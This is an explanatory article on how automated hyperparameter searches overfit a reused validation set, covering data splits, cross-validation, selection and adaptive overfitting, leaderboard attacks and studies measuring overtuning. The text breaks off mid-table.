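# How a fixed validation set lets an automated search overfit, and how data splits are used to prevent it

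## What does an automated search do with training, validation and test data?

Supervised machine learning fits predictive models to examples labelled with the right answer. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the predictions match the labels well. The algorithm also has hyperparameters, which are options it does not adjust itself, such as how complicated a model it may build. These often make a large difference to the result. Setting them by hand is tedious and hard to reproduce, so practitioners commonly use an automated search, a program that tries many settings, scores each on labelled data kept out of training, and keeps whichever scores best.

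A model overfits when it matches accidental features of its training data and so does worse on new data than on old. An automated search can overfit in much the same way. If it scores every setting on the same small validation set, it may choose one that happens to suit that set rather than one that works well in general. Most remedies concern how, and how often, to divide the available examples between training and validation.

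*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Yogatama and colleagues published in 2015. They used logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to predict whether reviews of electronics products were positive or negative, and searched over seven hyperparameters. Four governed how to turn text into numbers (for example, whether to count single words or runs of up to three). The other three were the type and strength of a penalty on complicated solutions, and the precision at which fitting stops. Five of the seven take only a few values each, which makes 72 combinations, but the other two can take any value in a range, so the search could not try every setting. The tuned model reached 91.56% accuracy, against 91.58% and 92.22% for two convolutional neural networks, then the leading method.

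A candidate is anything that a search proposes and scores. In this experiment, each candidate was a combination of seven settings. In other searches, a candidate may be a whole pipeline of processing steps or a program.

### True error, and why it takes three sets of data

A good candidate is one that makes few mistakes on reviews nobody has labelled yet. To put this exactly, let L(y, f(x)) be the loss when the model f predicts f(x) and the right answer is y. The true error of f, also called its generalization error, is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the data:

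R(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the probability that the model gets the next review wrong. We can only estimate R(f) from a sample, because we don't have the full distribution of reviews.

A model's performance on new data has to be estimated from examples that played no part in producing the model. *Cross-validation*, a page in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, gives the extreme case of a model that merely repeats its training labels, which would score perfectly on the training examples but predict nothing useful about new data. Training examples are also unsuitable for choosing hyperparameters. Franceschi and colleagues point out that minimising the training objective over both the penalty strength and the model's parameters would always select the weakest available penalty.

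So the search needs a second body of data, and whoever runs it needs a third:

- The *training set* is for fitting each candidate's parameters.
- The *validation set* is for scoring the fitted candidates, and the search uses those scores to choose among them.
- The *test set* is for reporting how good the chosen candidate is, and has no influence on the choice.

A search needs a separate test set because the winner's validation score is biased upwards once that score has been used to choose it. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) describes the usual procedure, which is to split the data three ways, fit every candidate on the training set, score them all on the validation set and pick the best. One may then refit the winner on the training and validation sets together, since more data usually helps, and score it on the test set.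 If the researcher goes back to try something else because of that score, the test set has become a second validation set.

Validation scores can be useful without being accurate. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If every estimate is ten points too low, the order doesn't change and the search still picks the best model. But errors that differ between candidates can mislead the search.

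### Three ways to divide 1,000 reviews

Suppose someone has 1,000 labelled reviews and sets 200 aside as a test set. The search can use the remaining 800 in three common ways.

**Holdout.** The simplest is a single split, say 600 reviews for training and 200 for validation. Every candidate trains once and gets one score. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe the trade-off. The 600 training reviews are fewer than the 800 one could have used, so the candidates look somewhat worse than they would after training on everything. Moving reviews from validation to training reduces this bias but leaves a smaller and noisier validation set. Even 200 is not many. A model with a true error of 10% will get 20 of them wrong on average, but 16 or 24 would be unremarkable, so its measured error could easily be 8% or 12%. (A common rule of thumb is to train on about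 two thirds of the data.)

**K-fold cross-validation** splits the 800 reviews into k equal parts, called folds. With k = 5, each fold holds 160 reviews. The search trains the candidate on four folds (640 reviews) and tests its predictions on the fifth. It does this five times, leaving out a different fold each time, and averages the five results to get the candidate's score. Each review counts towards the score exactly once, and the training sets are a little larger than under holdout, but each candidate has to be trained five times instead of once. The test set is not used.

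The five results are not fully independent, because any two of the training sets share 480 of their 640 reviews. This can make confidence intervals too narrow. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) ran a simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features and computed the standard 90% confidence intervals from cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the expected 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide.

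Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many such datasets better than it estimates the error of the one model in hand. The same holds for a single split. This probably matters little for a search, because a candidate is more like a training procedure than a single trained model.

The division into five folds was random, and a different division would have given a somewhat different score. **Repeated cross-validation** therefore shuffles the 800 reviews, cuts them into five new folds, and runs the whole procedure again. With ten repetitions, the score is an average over 50 trained models, so it depends less on which reviews landed in which fold. Repetition does not add any reviews, so anything unrepresentative about the 800 as a whole still affects the score.

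The table shows what each method requires. The last column is for a search of 10,000 candidates, a typical size for one of the evolutionary tools described below.

| Method | Reviews per training run | Reviews that count towards the score | Training runs per candidate | Training runs for 10,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 600 | 200, once each | 1 | 10,000 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 640 | 800, once each | 5 | 50,000 |
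| 5-fold, repeated 10 times | 640 | 800, ten times each | 50 | 500,000 |

Bischl and colleagues recommend repeated cross-validation with many repetitions for datasets of fewer than 500 examples, 5- or 10-fold cross-validation from there up to about 50,000, and a single holdout split beyond that. The 1,000 reviews would therefore need 5 or 10 folds. Inside a search, the same authors say two folds or plain holdout may be enough, because the search only has to rank candidates correctly. Much of the dispute is about whether such a quick, noisy score can rank thousands of candidates correctly.

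### The search loop

Nearly all automated searches propose a candidate, train it on the training set, score it on the validation set, and record the candidate and its score. They repeat these steps until they run out of time or money. The split is usually fixed, so every candidate gets the same training and validation examples.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) gives notation for this. A search tries candidates λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_T. After t steps, the incumbent is the candidate with the lowest validation error among the first t. The incumbent's validation error can therefore only fall or stay level as the search continues. Its true error can rise or fall, and the search doesn't measure it. A researcher can estimate the true error with a test set that the search doesn't use.

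Searches differ mainly in how they come up with the next candidate.

**Random search** draws each hyperparameter independently from a range fixed in advance, and earlier scores have no effect on later draws. Often only a few hyperparameters matter much, and random search tests more values of those than a grid with the same number of candidates. If only one of two hyperparameters matters, a grid of three values for each uses nine candidates but tests only three values of the one that matters, while nine random draws test nine. Franceschi and colleagues calculate that if three hyperparameters matter and each has to fall in the right half of its range, one draw in eight succeeds on average, and 23 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success, however many irrelevant hyperparameters there are. Random search uses validation scores only once, to pick the winner.

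**Bayesian optimization** uses the past scores to choose what to try next. It starts with a batch of candidates, typically random ones, and fits a second, much cheaper model to their scores. This surrogate model gives, for any untried candidate, a predicted validation error and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function combines the two into a single number, and the search proposes the candidate for which that number is highest. A classic choice is the expected improvement,

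EI(λ) = E[ max(β − f̂(λ), 0) ]

where β is the lowest validation error so far and f̂(λ) is the surrogate's uncertain prediction for λ. The value is high where the surrogate predicts a low error, and also where it is so uncertain that a low error is a real possibility. In an illustration by Franceschi and colleagues with a single hyperparameter, the search has no scores between 7 and 11, so expected improvement peaks there and the next candidate is 8.5. Scoring it removes most of the uncertainty. The peak then moves to about 2.7, very near the true minimum.

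At the end, a Bayesian search can return either the candidate with the best observed score or the one that the surrogate model predicts will score best. Bischl and colleagues note that the second option smooths out some of the noise in individual scores.

**Evolutionary search** keeps a population of candidates. A candidate's fitness is its score, usually the validation score. Each round, or generation, begins with selection, in which the search picks parents from the population, often favouring the fitter ones. It then makes new candidates in two ways. Mutation changes one or a few of a parent's settings at random. Crossover mixes the settings of two parents, so a new review classifier might take its word counts from one and its penalty from the other. The search scores the new candidates, keeps the fittest candidates and discards the rest. Many versions also use elitism, which passes the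 best candidates unchanged into the next generation. With a fixed split there is no reason to score such a survivor again, so one lucky score can keep it in the population for a long time.

TPOT, a tool that evolves complete machine learning pipelines, is a good example of the scale. Evans, Xue and Zhang (2020), in *Improving generalisation of AutoML systems with dynamic fitness evaluations*, explain that it represents each pipeline as a tree, with a predictive model at the root and preparatory steps, such as rescaling the data or selecting features, below it. Crossover and mutation operate on these trees. By default the search runs for 100 generations with a population of 100, which according to TPOT's *What to expect from AutoML software* comes to 10,000 pipelines. (Strictly it is 10,100, as TPOT scores the starting population too.)

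In some newer searches, a language model makes the changes. It receives an existing program, often with its score, and writes a modified version. The search scores and chooses among candidates as before.

Evans and colleagues write that standard TPOT computes every pipeline's fitness on the same five folds, over what may be hundreds or thousands of generations. A validation set of 200 reviews, for example, allows only 201 different accuracy scores. If a search tries 10,000 candidates, many of them must tie, and a single review can decide which one leads. It is then unclear how good the winner really is, and whether another way of splitting the data would have found a better one.

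## Why does a search on one fixed validation set end up favouring lucky candidates?

A search that picks the highest of many validation scores tends to pick a candidate that happens to suit the validation set. If it also uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, as Bayesian and evolutionary searches do, the overfitting can build up over the search. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, call the effect of picking the highest score selection-based overfitting, and the effect of building on earlier scores adaptive overfitting. Random search is prone only to selection-based overfitting, because its earlier scores don't influence its later proposals.

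### The best of many noisy scores

A classifier whose true accuracy is 85% will get 425 of 500 validation reviews right on average, but the number will vary from one set of 500 reviews to another. The standard error, which is the typical gap between measured and true accuracy, is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

Suppose a search tries 100 candidates that all have a true accuracy of exactly 85% and make independent errors. Their scores will average close to 85%, but the search keeps the highest, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The selected candidate therefore scores about 89%, 4 points too high. Under the same assumptions, the bias is about 2.5 points with ten candidates, 5.2 with 1,000, and 6 with the 10,000 pipelines of a default TPOT run. It grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm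 of the number of candidates, so going from 100 to 1,000 candidates raises it only from 4.0 to 5.2 points.

Real candidates do not have independent errors, because the search scores them all on the same reviews. If the validation set contains many sarcastic reviews, every classifier will probably do worse on it. This is split difficulty, the part of a split's effect that is the same for all candidates. The rest is split-specific luck, which comes from a chance match between one candidate and that split. A simple model of candidate i's score separates the two:

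score_i = true accuracy + s · ( √r · Z + √(1 − r) · Z_i )

Here s is the standard error, r is the correlation between the errors of any two candidates, and Z and the Z_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Z is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the Z_i can make one candidate look better than another. The expected bias of the winner is therefore the independent-error figure multiplied by √(1 − r):

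| Candidates, all truly 85% accurate | Winner's bias if r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 points | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 3.7 | 1.6 |

In practice, candidates' scores can be highly correlated. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied entries to a photo-quality prediction competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. They randomly split the data for the final ranking in half 20 times and scored the top 50 entries on each half. The 50 scores mostly moved together from split to split. Blum and Hardt attributed this to the best entries using related classifiers that failed on roughly the same examples.

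Picking a lucky candidate does harm beyond an inflated score only when some candidates are better than others. Suppose 99 of the 100 candidates have a true accuracy of 85% and one has 86%. With independent errors, the better candidate wins only about 4% of the time, compared with 1% if the winner were chosen at random. With correlated errors (r = 0.75), its chances rise to about 12%. The search loses at most one percentage point of true accuracy here. The possible loss is larger when the candidates differ more, but a candidate that is far behind also needs more luck to win.

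Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, state the same condition in general form. They write each score as a true accuracy plus an accidental bias that depends on both the candidate and the dataset. Choosing by validation score picks the better of two candidates when the true difference between them is larger than the difference between their biases. They also measured how many candidates it takes before selection has a detectable effect, using five benchmarks (two on images or image-like signals and three on language), eight model architectures for each and 36,000 trained models. In each run they drew 30 random hyperparameter settings, picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. Any advantage for the setting picked by test accuracy comes from using the test scores to choose it.

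The advantage was detectable with three settings on four of the benchmarks, and with about 15 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. It was usually small compared with other sources of noise, such as how the data happened to fall into the splits, and the ranking of the architectures barely changed when all of them had the same access to the test set. However, the search was short, at thirty random draws, and it was not adaptive.

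A search can also use the validation set more often than its number of candidates suggests. Many neural network training runs save several checkpoints, copies of the model at different stages of training, and keep whichever does best on the validation data. *GeNeX* (2026), a paper on evolving neural networks, argues that the risk of overfitting increases with the number of candidates multiplied by the number of checkpoints per run. It adds that building a team of models by repeatedly adding whichever one most improves the validation score creates another round of selection with each addition. By the reasoning above, checkpoints from one run should add less bias than the same number of separate candidates, because they are likely to make similar mistakes.

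Ng (1997), in *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, described overfitting to validation data as folklore that needed explaining. Surprisingly, Ng found that when the validation data are noisy and there are many candidates, it can be better to choose one with a higher validation error over others with lower errors.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of the 500 validation labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would disagree with all 50 and score 90%. A classifier that scores 92% agrees with 460 labels, of which at most 450 are correct, so it must have matched at least ten wrong ones. The search would rank it above the perfect classifier even though it makes at least ten mistakes that the perfect classifier avoids.

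Ng's remedy was an algorithm called LOOCVCV. According to Schneider and colleagues, it estimates how good the best of n candidates would truly be for different values of n, and finds the n beyond which adding candidates stops helping. It then uses that n to decide how far down the ranking to pick. It beat the usual rule on noisy synthetic data, but with less noise it could be too conservative and pass over candidates that really were the best.

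### Building on lucky candidates

A search that tries 100 candidates and only keeps the best one doesn't use the information about the validation set in the other 99 scores. Using those scores as well can make a search overfit much faster.

If 1,000 reviews are labelled by coin flips, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50%. Someone who cannot see the labels could submit 100 lists of random guesses and learn only the accuracy of each list. The best list would score about 54%, by the same calculation as before, only because it was selected as the highest of 100.

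The person can do better with the same 100 scores:

1. Reverse every answer in each list that scored below 50%. A list that scored 48% becomes one that scores 52%. All 100 lists now score at least 50%, and on average they score about 51.3%.
2. For each review, take a vote among the 100 lists and answer with the majority.

On any one review, 51.3 of the 100 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is therefore right about 60% of the time, so the combined list scores about 60%. Its accuracy on new reviews is still 50%, because the scores contained information only about these 1,000 labels.

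The gap between picking and voting widens quickly as the number of lists grows:

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best single list | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 78.8% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt analysed a version of this strategy as an attack on competition leaderboards. Their version drops the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which leaves about half as many votes and would give about 57% in the example with 100 lists. They proved that with k lists and n labels, the vote beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The attack still works when scores are rounded, as long as the rounding error is no larger than about 1/√n. For 4,000 labels that limit is 0.016, and Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places was much finer.

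They also simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The score on those 4,000 was strongly biased, while the final list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000. In the university lecture *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) extend the attack by weighting each list's vote by how far its score was from 50%, and show an overestimate of about ten points for 1,000 labels and 100 lists.

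The procedure resembles an evolutionary search, which discards candidates with below-average fitness and combines the survivors. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) point out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that their improved version of the attack combines its lists by essentially the same rule as AdaBoost, a standard method for turning many weak classifiers into a strong one. A Bayesian search does something related when it fits its surrogate model to all past scores. If several lucky candidates lie close together, the surrogate predicts a low error for that region and the search proposes more candidates there.

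Most searches, however, have much less freedom than the person submitting lists. The review classifier in the earlier example had seven hyperparameters, and no combination of them lets the search choose the classifier's answer to review number 317. Each candidate has to learn from the training set, so the search can only exploit quirks of the validation set that some trained classifier happens to match. A search that evolves whole programs or assembles teams of models has more freedom. This is one reason to expect adaptation to matter more in some searches than in others. The theory in the next few paragraphs assumes no limits on the search's freedom, so it gives only the worst case.

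### How much data many looks require

In this theory, the search makes a query each time it submits a candidate and gets back its score on the validation set. The queries are non-adaptive if the search fixed all its candidates before seeing any score, and adaptive if later candidates may depend on earlier scores. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, gives hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example of adaptive reuse.

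For non-adaptive queries there is a simple guarantee. If n is the size of the validation set and k the number of candidates, the probability that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 fixed candidates, about 5,900 validation examples are enough to be 95% sure that every score is within 3 percentage points of its true value. With a million candidates, the figure is about 9,700. A thousand times as many candidates needs only about 65% more data because the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

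Adaptive queries require far more labels. With k lists and n coin-flip labels, the majority vote beats chance by roughly √(k/n)/π when k is much smaller than n. Limiting that advantage to 3 percentage points takes about 113,000 labels for 1,000 lists and about 113 million for a million lists. A guarantee that covers every possible strategy, including this one, must therefore require at least that many labels.

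*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) compares how much data adaptive and non-adaptive queries require. With non-adaptive queries, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries. With adaptive queries answered by the plain average on the data, it grows in direct proportion to the number of queries, as it would if every candidate were scored on a fresh validation set.

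They give a small example in which one can calculate the bias exactly. An analyst has n examples with d attributes each, and every attribute is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst wants a weighted sum of the attributes with a high average value. So the analyst checks whether each attribute's average in the data is positive or negative, gives it a weight of that sign, and makes all the weights equal in size, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The true average of any such sum is zero. The analyst will measure, on average,

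√(2/π) · √(d/n)

With 100 attributes and 1,000 examples, the bias is 0.25, about eight times the standard error of a sum chosen in advance. The search could have submitted all 100 sign checks at once, so a single step of adaptation produces the whole bias.

The data needed can grow in proportion to the number of adaptive queries when the validation set returns exact scores. Adding noise to the scores, or releasing a new score only for a clear improvement, can allow many more adaptive queries with the same data.

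People do not always overfit a validation set as much as they could. Dwork and colleagues wrote that Kaggle competitions frequently show significant overfitting to the public leaderboard. But Roelofs and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had also found little in the photo-quality competition, where 200 teams made 1,830 submissions scored on 3,600 public examples.

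Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation. If people use the score only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best, they take very little information from the validation set. With random attempts, each new record makes the next one harder to reach, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. This explanation seems plausible for people, who also have their own ideas to guide them. It is less reassuring for a Bayesian search, which feeds every score into its surrogate model.

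### Why more classes help

The coin-flip example is unusually easy to exploit because it has only two possible labels. If a list gets a review wrong, the other label must be right, so reversing a bad list produces a good one. With ten possible labels, knowing that an answer is wrong rules out only one of the ten. The scores of random guesses also vary less. On 1,000 labels with ten classes, a list of random guesses scores 10% on average, with a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for two classes. The best of 100 such ten-class lists therefore scores only about 12.4%.

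Feldman and colleagues proved that with m classes, n validation examples and a number of queries k that is not too large, no strategy can beat chance by more than about √(k/(nm)), ignoring a logarithmic factor. The number of queries needed to reach a given amount of overfitting therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to m. The best practical attack they found achieves only about √(k/(nm²)), and they conjecture that attacks of its type, which treat each example separately, cannot do better.

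They also tried to overfit deliberately to ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. The attacker started with a model that was about 75% accurate and knew its predictive scores for every class and image. Using those scores as a guide to the labels helped only a little, and concentrating on the images where the model was least confident helped somewhat more. The most effective method was to assume that the right answer was one of the model's top two guesses, which reduces the problem from 1,000 classes to two. With 5,000 queries, the best attack overfitted by about 3 points. In the coin-flip example, the vote gained ten points with the same ratio of one query for every ten labels.

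Feldman and colleagues suggest treating m as the number of labels that the model cannot rule out for an example, and n as the number of examples that are hard to classify. A search over good classifiers may therefore be closer to the two-class case, even when there are many labels. But most validation examples in such a search are easy, and the search has little to gain from those.

### Measuring both effects in real searches

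Until recently, few researchers had measured adaptive overfitting separately in an ordinary hyperparameter search. Schröder and colleagues did so on 64 datasets, 48 for classification (29 with two classes and 19 with more) and 16 for regression, where the model predicts a number. Each candidate was a complete pipeline, including several preparatory steps and one of 17 classifiers or 15 regression methods. They ran a random search and a Bayesian search 100 times each on every dataset, with 250 candidates per run. For datasets of more than 3,000 examples, they used 1,000 for training, 500 for validation and the rest for testing. They split the others 40/20/40.

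For each candidate they computed the gap between its test error and its validation error. A positive gap means that the validation score was flattering. They then averaged the gaps in two ways:

- *The gap of the winner* is the average, over the 100 runs, for the candidate that was leading at a given point. It contains both selection-based and adaptive overfitting.
- *The gap of the proposals* is the average for whatever candidate the search proposed at a given step, whether or not it scored well. Nobody has picked these candidates for their scores, so selection does not inflate the average.

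In a random search, the 200th proposal is drawn in the same way as the first, so the average gap should stay around zero. If the gap of the proposals rises as a search goes on, the search must be moving towards candidates that suit the validation set. Split difficulty should not affect this test much, because a hard or easy split shifts all the gaps in a run by about the same amount and so cannot easily produce a trend.

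On the Adult dataset, a two-class task with 48,842 examples, early proposals in the Bayesian search looked, on average, about as good on the validation set as they really were. By the end, the average proposal looked about 0.8 points better than it really was, and the winner after 250 steps looked 2.2 points better. Both adaptation and selection therefore contributed to the winner's gap, with adaptation probably accounting for the smaller part. If 250 equally good candidates made independent errors, the selection bias would be about 4.5 points on 500 examples. The observed gap is about half that, as expected if the candidates share many of their errors and only some are good enough to compete for first place.

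The trend was statistically significant on 41 of the 48 classification datasets: 25 of the 29 with two classes and 16 of the 19 with more. Schröder and colleagues used a strict correction for testing many datasets, so few of these results are likely to be false alarms. On average, the winner of a Bayesian search looked 3.3 points better than it was on two-class tasks and 2.9 points better on the others. The median was 2.3 points for both, so a few datasets with large gaps raise the averages.

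Ten-fold cross-validation reduced the problem but did not remove it. On the Adult data, the winner's gap fell from 2.2 to 1.3 points, and the average late proposal still scored about 0.5 points too high. Schröder and colleagues tried this on only four datasets, all with two classes, because of the computation required. The upward trend was significant on all four, and the winners' gaps ranged from 1.0 to 3.7 points.

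The trend was weaker on tasks with more than two classes, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is thin (p = 0.03). Schröder (2024), a master's thesis also called *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, had examined the same numbers of classification and regression tasks and found that the number of classes made no difference. The result for regression was clearer, with only 3 of the 16 tasks showing significant adaptive overfitting, which surprised the researchers. The theory for classification does not carry over directly, since a regression error can be any size and a few extreme examples can dominate the score, so it is hard to say whether the result would hold on other regression tasks.

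A larger validation set reduces overfitting from selection more than overfitting from adaptation. Schröder and colleagues kept the training set at 1,000 examples and varied the validation set from 100 to 10,000 on the same four datasets. On the Adult data with 100 validation examples, the gap for the winner of a Bayesian search was 1.1 times the gap for the winner of a random search. With 5,000 examples it was 3.3 times as large, because the random search's gap had shrunk much more than the Bayesian search's. The other datasets gave similar results. So a validation set of several thousand examples, which would be plenty for a fixed list of candidates, may still allow some adaptive overfitting.

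Other researchers have found less overfitting. Fabris and Freitas (2019), as reported by Schneider and colleagues, ran the automated tool Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets and found no significant relationship between the number of search steps and the size of the gap. Schröder and colleagues object that this study used a single run per dataset and that Auto-sklearn combines several good candidates at the end, which tends to reduce overfitting. A trend of less than one point over 250 steps would be hard to see in a single run, so the two results may well be compatible.

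*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several search methods over 200 steps and found that validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps late in the search. In one of its two benchmarks, both stopped improving at the same time. The paper attributes this to a limited set of candidates, which left the search with no better options before it had much chance to overfit. Its 200 steps, like the 250 in Schröder's experiments, are also few compared with the thousands in a typical evolutionary run.

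An inflated score does not by itself mean that the search chose badly. In Schröder's experiments, Bayesian search had larger gaps than random search but still found candidates that did better on the test set. Wrong scores do no harm if they still rank the candidates correctly, as in Raschka's example of three models. Schneider and colleagues state formally that a search can end up with a worse candidate than one it had already held only if some score is misleading, but that misleading scores do not always cause this.

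Even so, overfitting to the validation set seemed to do real harm on the Adult data. After a certain number of steps, the selected candidate's validation accuracy kept rising, especially in the Bayesian search, but its test accuracy stopped improving. The search had already tried candidates that did better on the test set than the one it selected, but it rejected them because their validation scores were lower.

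## How often does this do real damage?

A search can inflate its scores without choosing badly, so Schneider and colleagues measure the inflated score and the worse choice separately.

### Four measures

Suppose a search tries five review classifiers in this order:

| Candidate | Validation error | True error | Takes the lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 32% | yes |
| 2 | 27% | 28% | yes |
| 3 | 28% | 25% | no |
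| 4 | 24% | 29% | yes |
| 5 | 26% | 31% | no |

The incumbent is candidate 1, then 2, then 4, and the search returns candidate 4. Candidate 3 is truly the best but never becomes the incumbent, because its validation error is one point higher than candidate 2's.

For a candidate λ, let V(λ) be its validation error and R(λ) its true error. Let λ_t be the candidate tried at step t, λ*_t the incumbent after step t, and T the last step. The minima below are over all steps t from 1 to T.

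| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-overfitting | R(λ*_T) − V(λ*_T) | 29 − 24 = 5 points |
| Overtuning | R(λ*_T) − min R(λ*_t) | 29 − 28 = 1 point |
| Relative overtuning | overtuning ÷ ( R(λ*_1) − min R(λ*_t) ) | 1 ÷ (32 − 28) = 0.25 |
| Test regret | R(λ*_T) − min R(λ_t) | 29 − 25 = 4 points |

The winner looks 5 points better than it is, but stopping after candidate 2 would have saved only one point, a quarter of the 4 points the search had gained by then. Test regret is larger than overtuning because it also counts candidate 3.

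If candidate 4 had a true error of 33%, relative overtuning would be 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. Any value above 1 means the search ended with a worse model than the first one it tried, which Schneider and colleagues call severe overtuning. If every candidate's true error were instead exactly 5 points above its validation error, meta-overfitting would still be 5 points, but the other three measures would be zero.

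Overtuning measures a search only against its own earlier results, so it is a poor way to choose between searches. Schneider and colleagues give the example of one search that tries a single candidate, with a true error of 35%, and another that tries ten and ends with a candidate at 22% after earlier selecting one at 20%. Only the longer search overtunes, but its result is much better. Relative overtuning can also look alarming when there was little to gain.

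### The first demonstration

The concern goes back largely to Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They used artificial data, points in a plane from four overlapping clusters, so they could compute any classifier's true error. On each of 1,000 samples of 64 points, an optimizer adjusted the hyperparameters of a kernel classifier, which labels a new point by its similarity to the training points. Each step lowered the error estimated by four-fold cross-validation.

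Averaged over the 1,000 samples, the cross-validation error kept falling for 100 steps, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The rise was much larger in the single sample that Cawley and Talbot plotted. The type of classifier was not the problem, since with 4,096 training points and hyperparameters tuned on the true error, it misclassified 12.5% of points, close to the lowest possible rate of about 12.4%.

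They then compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, mostly real, with 140 to 1,300 training examples. The simple version had one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the flexible version had a separate one for each feature, up to 60. Since the flexible version can always reproduce the simple one, it could not do worse if the search chose its settings perfectly. But it did significantly worse on most of the datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, its error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, although its cross-validation score was better. It did significantly better only on the dataset with the most training examples.

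This test made overfitting likely, because the optimizer followed the validation score directly and had many settings to adjust on little data. It doesn't show how common the problem is in ordinary searches.

### How common it is

To find out, Schneider and colleagues re-analysed seven published collections of searches that include validation and test results for every candidate. The collections are FCNet, LCBench, PD1, WDTB, TabRepo, TabZilla and one from a study of resplitting by Nagler and colleagues (2024). Schneider and colleagues used only the runs with fixed splits from that last collection.

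| Collection | What the searches tuned | Candidates per search | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | almost none |
| LCBench | neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | very little |
| PD1 | large neural networks on 18 tasks | at least 1,300 | very little |
| Nagler and colleagues | 4 algorithms on 10 two-class datasets | 500 | in over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
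| WDTB | 8 algorithms on 45 datasets | about 400 | mostly in classification scored by accuracy |
| TabRepo | 9 algorithms on 175 datasets | up to 200 | in over half of runs, severe in over 15% |
| TabZilla | about 20 algorithms on 176 classification datasets | about 29 | more with two classes than with many |

The longest searches had the least overtuning, so the number of candidates can't be the main cause. All seven collections used either random search or a fixed grid, and Schneider and colleagues treated the grid as a random search.

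There was no overtuning in about 60% of the pooled runs. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70% of runs and below 1 in 90%. In the remaining 10%, the final configuration did worse on the test set than the first one the search tried.

These percentages leave out about 38.5% of the runs. Schneider and colleagues excluded a run if its best incumbent beat the first configuration by less than 0.001 on the test set, which is 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Relative overtuning divides by that improvement, so it becomes meaningless when the improvement is close to zero. The excluded runs can still involve harm, because if no later incumbent beats the first configuration on the test set, the search ends no better than it started and may end worse.

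The 10% becomes about 6% of all runs if none of the excluded runs ended worse than they began, and about 45% if all of them did. The published percentages aren't enough to tell where in that range the true figure lies. Similarly, the share of all runs without overtuning could be anywhere from 37% to 75%.

TabZilla probably supplies most of the runs, since its design allows up to about 140,000, compared with 14,400 from Nagler and colleagues. The pooled percentages may therefore mainly describe TabZilla's searches, which try about 29 candidates each. Because the test sets are finite, the lowest test error among several incumbents is partly luck, which makes the measured overtuning somewhat too high. This may matter most for TabRepo, which tests on only a tenth of each dataset.

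### What raises the risk

Nagler and colleagues tested every combination of four algorithms, three performance metrics, three dataset sizes and four validation methods. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 14,400 random searches in that data to predict whether a search overtunes at all. A second model predicted the size of the relative overtuning when it occurs.

The first model's coefficients are logarithms of odds ratios, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The coefficient for repeated five-fold cross-validation is −0.48, which gives an odds ratio of e^−0.48, or 0.62. If half of all searches overtune with holdout, the odds are 1. Repeated cross-validation reduces the odds to 0.62, which means that 38% of searches overtune.

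The table compares each option with a baseline that uses Elastic Net (a linear model that penalizes large weights), holdout validation, 500 examples and accuracy as the metric.

| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Typical relative overtuning, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Five random holdout splits | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
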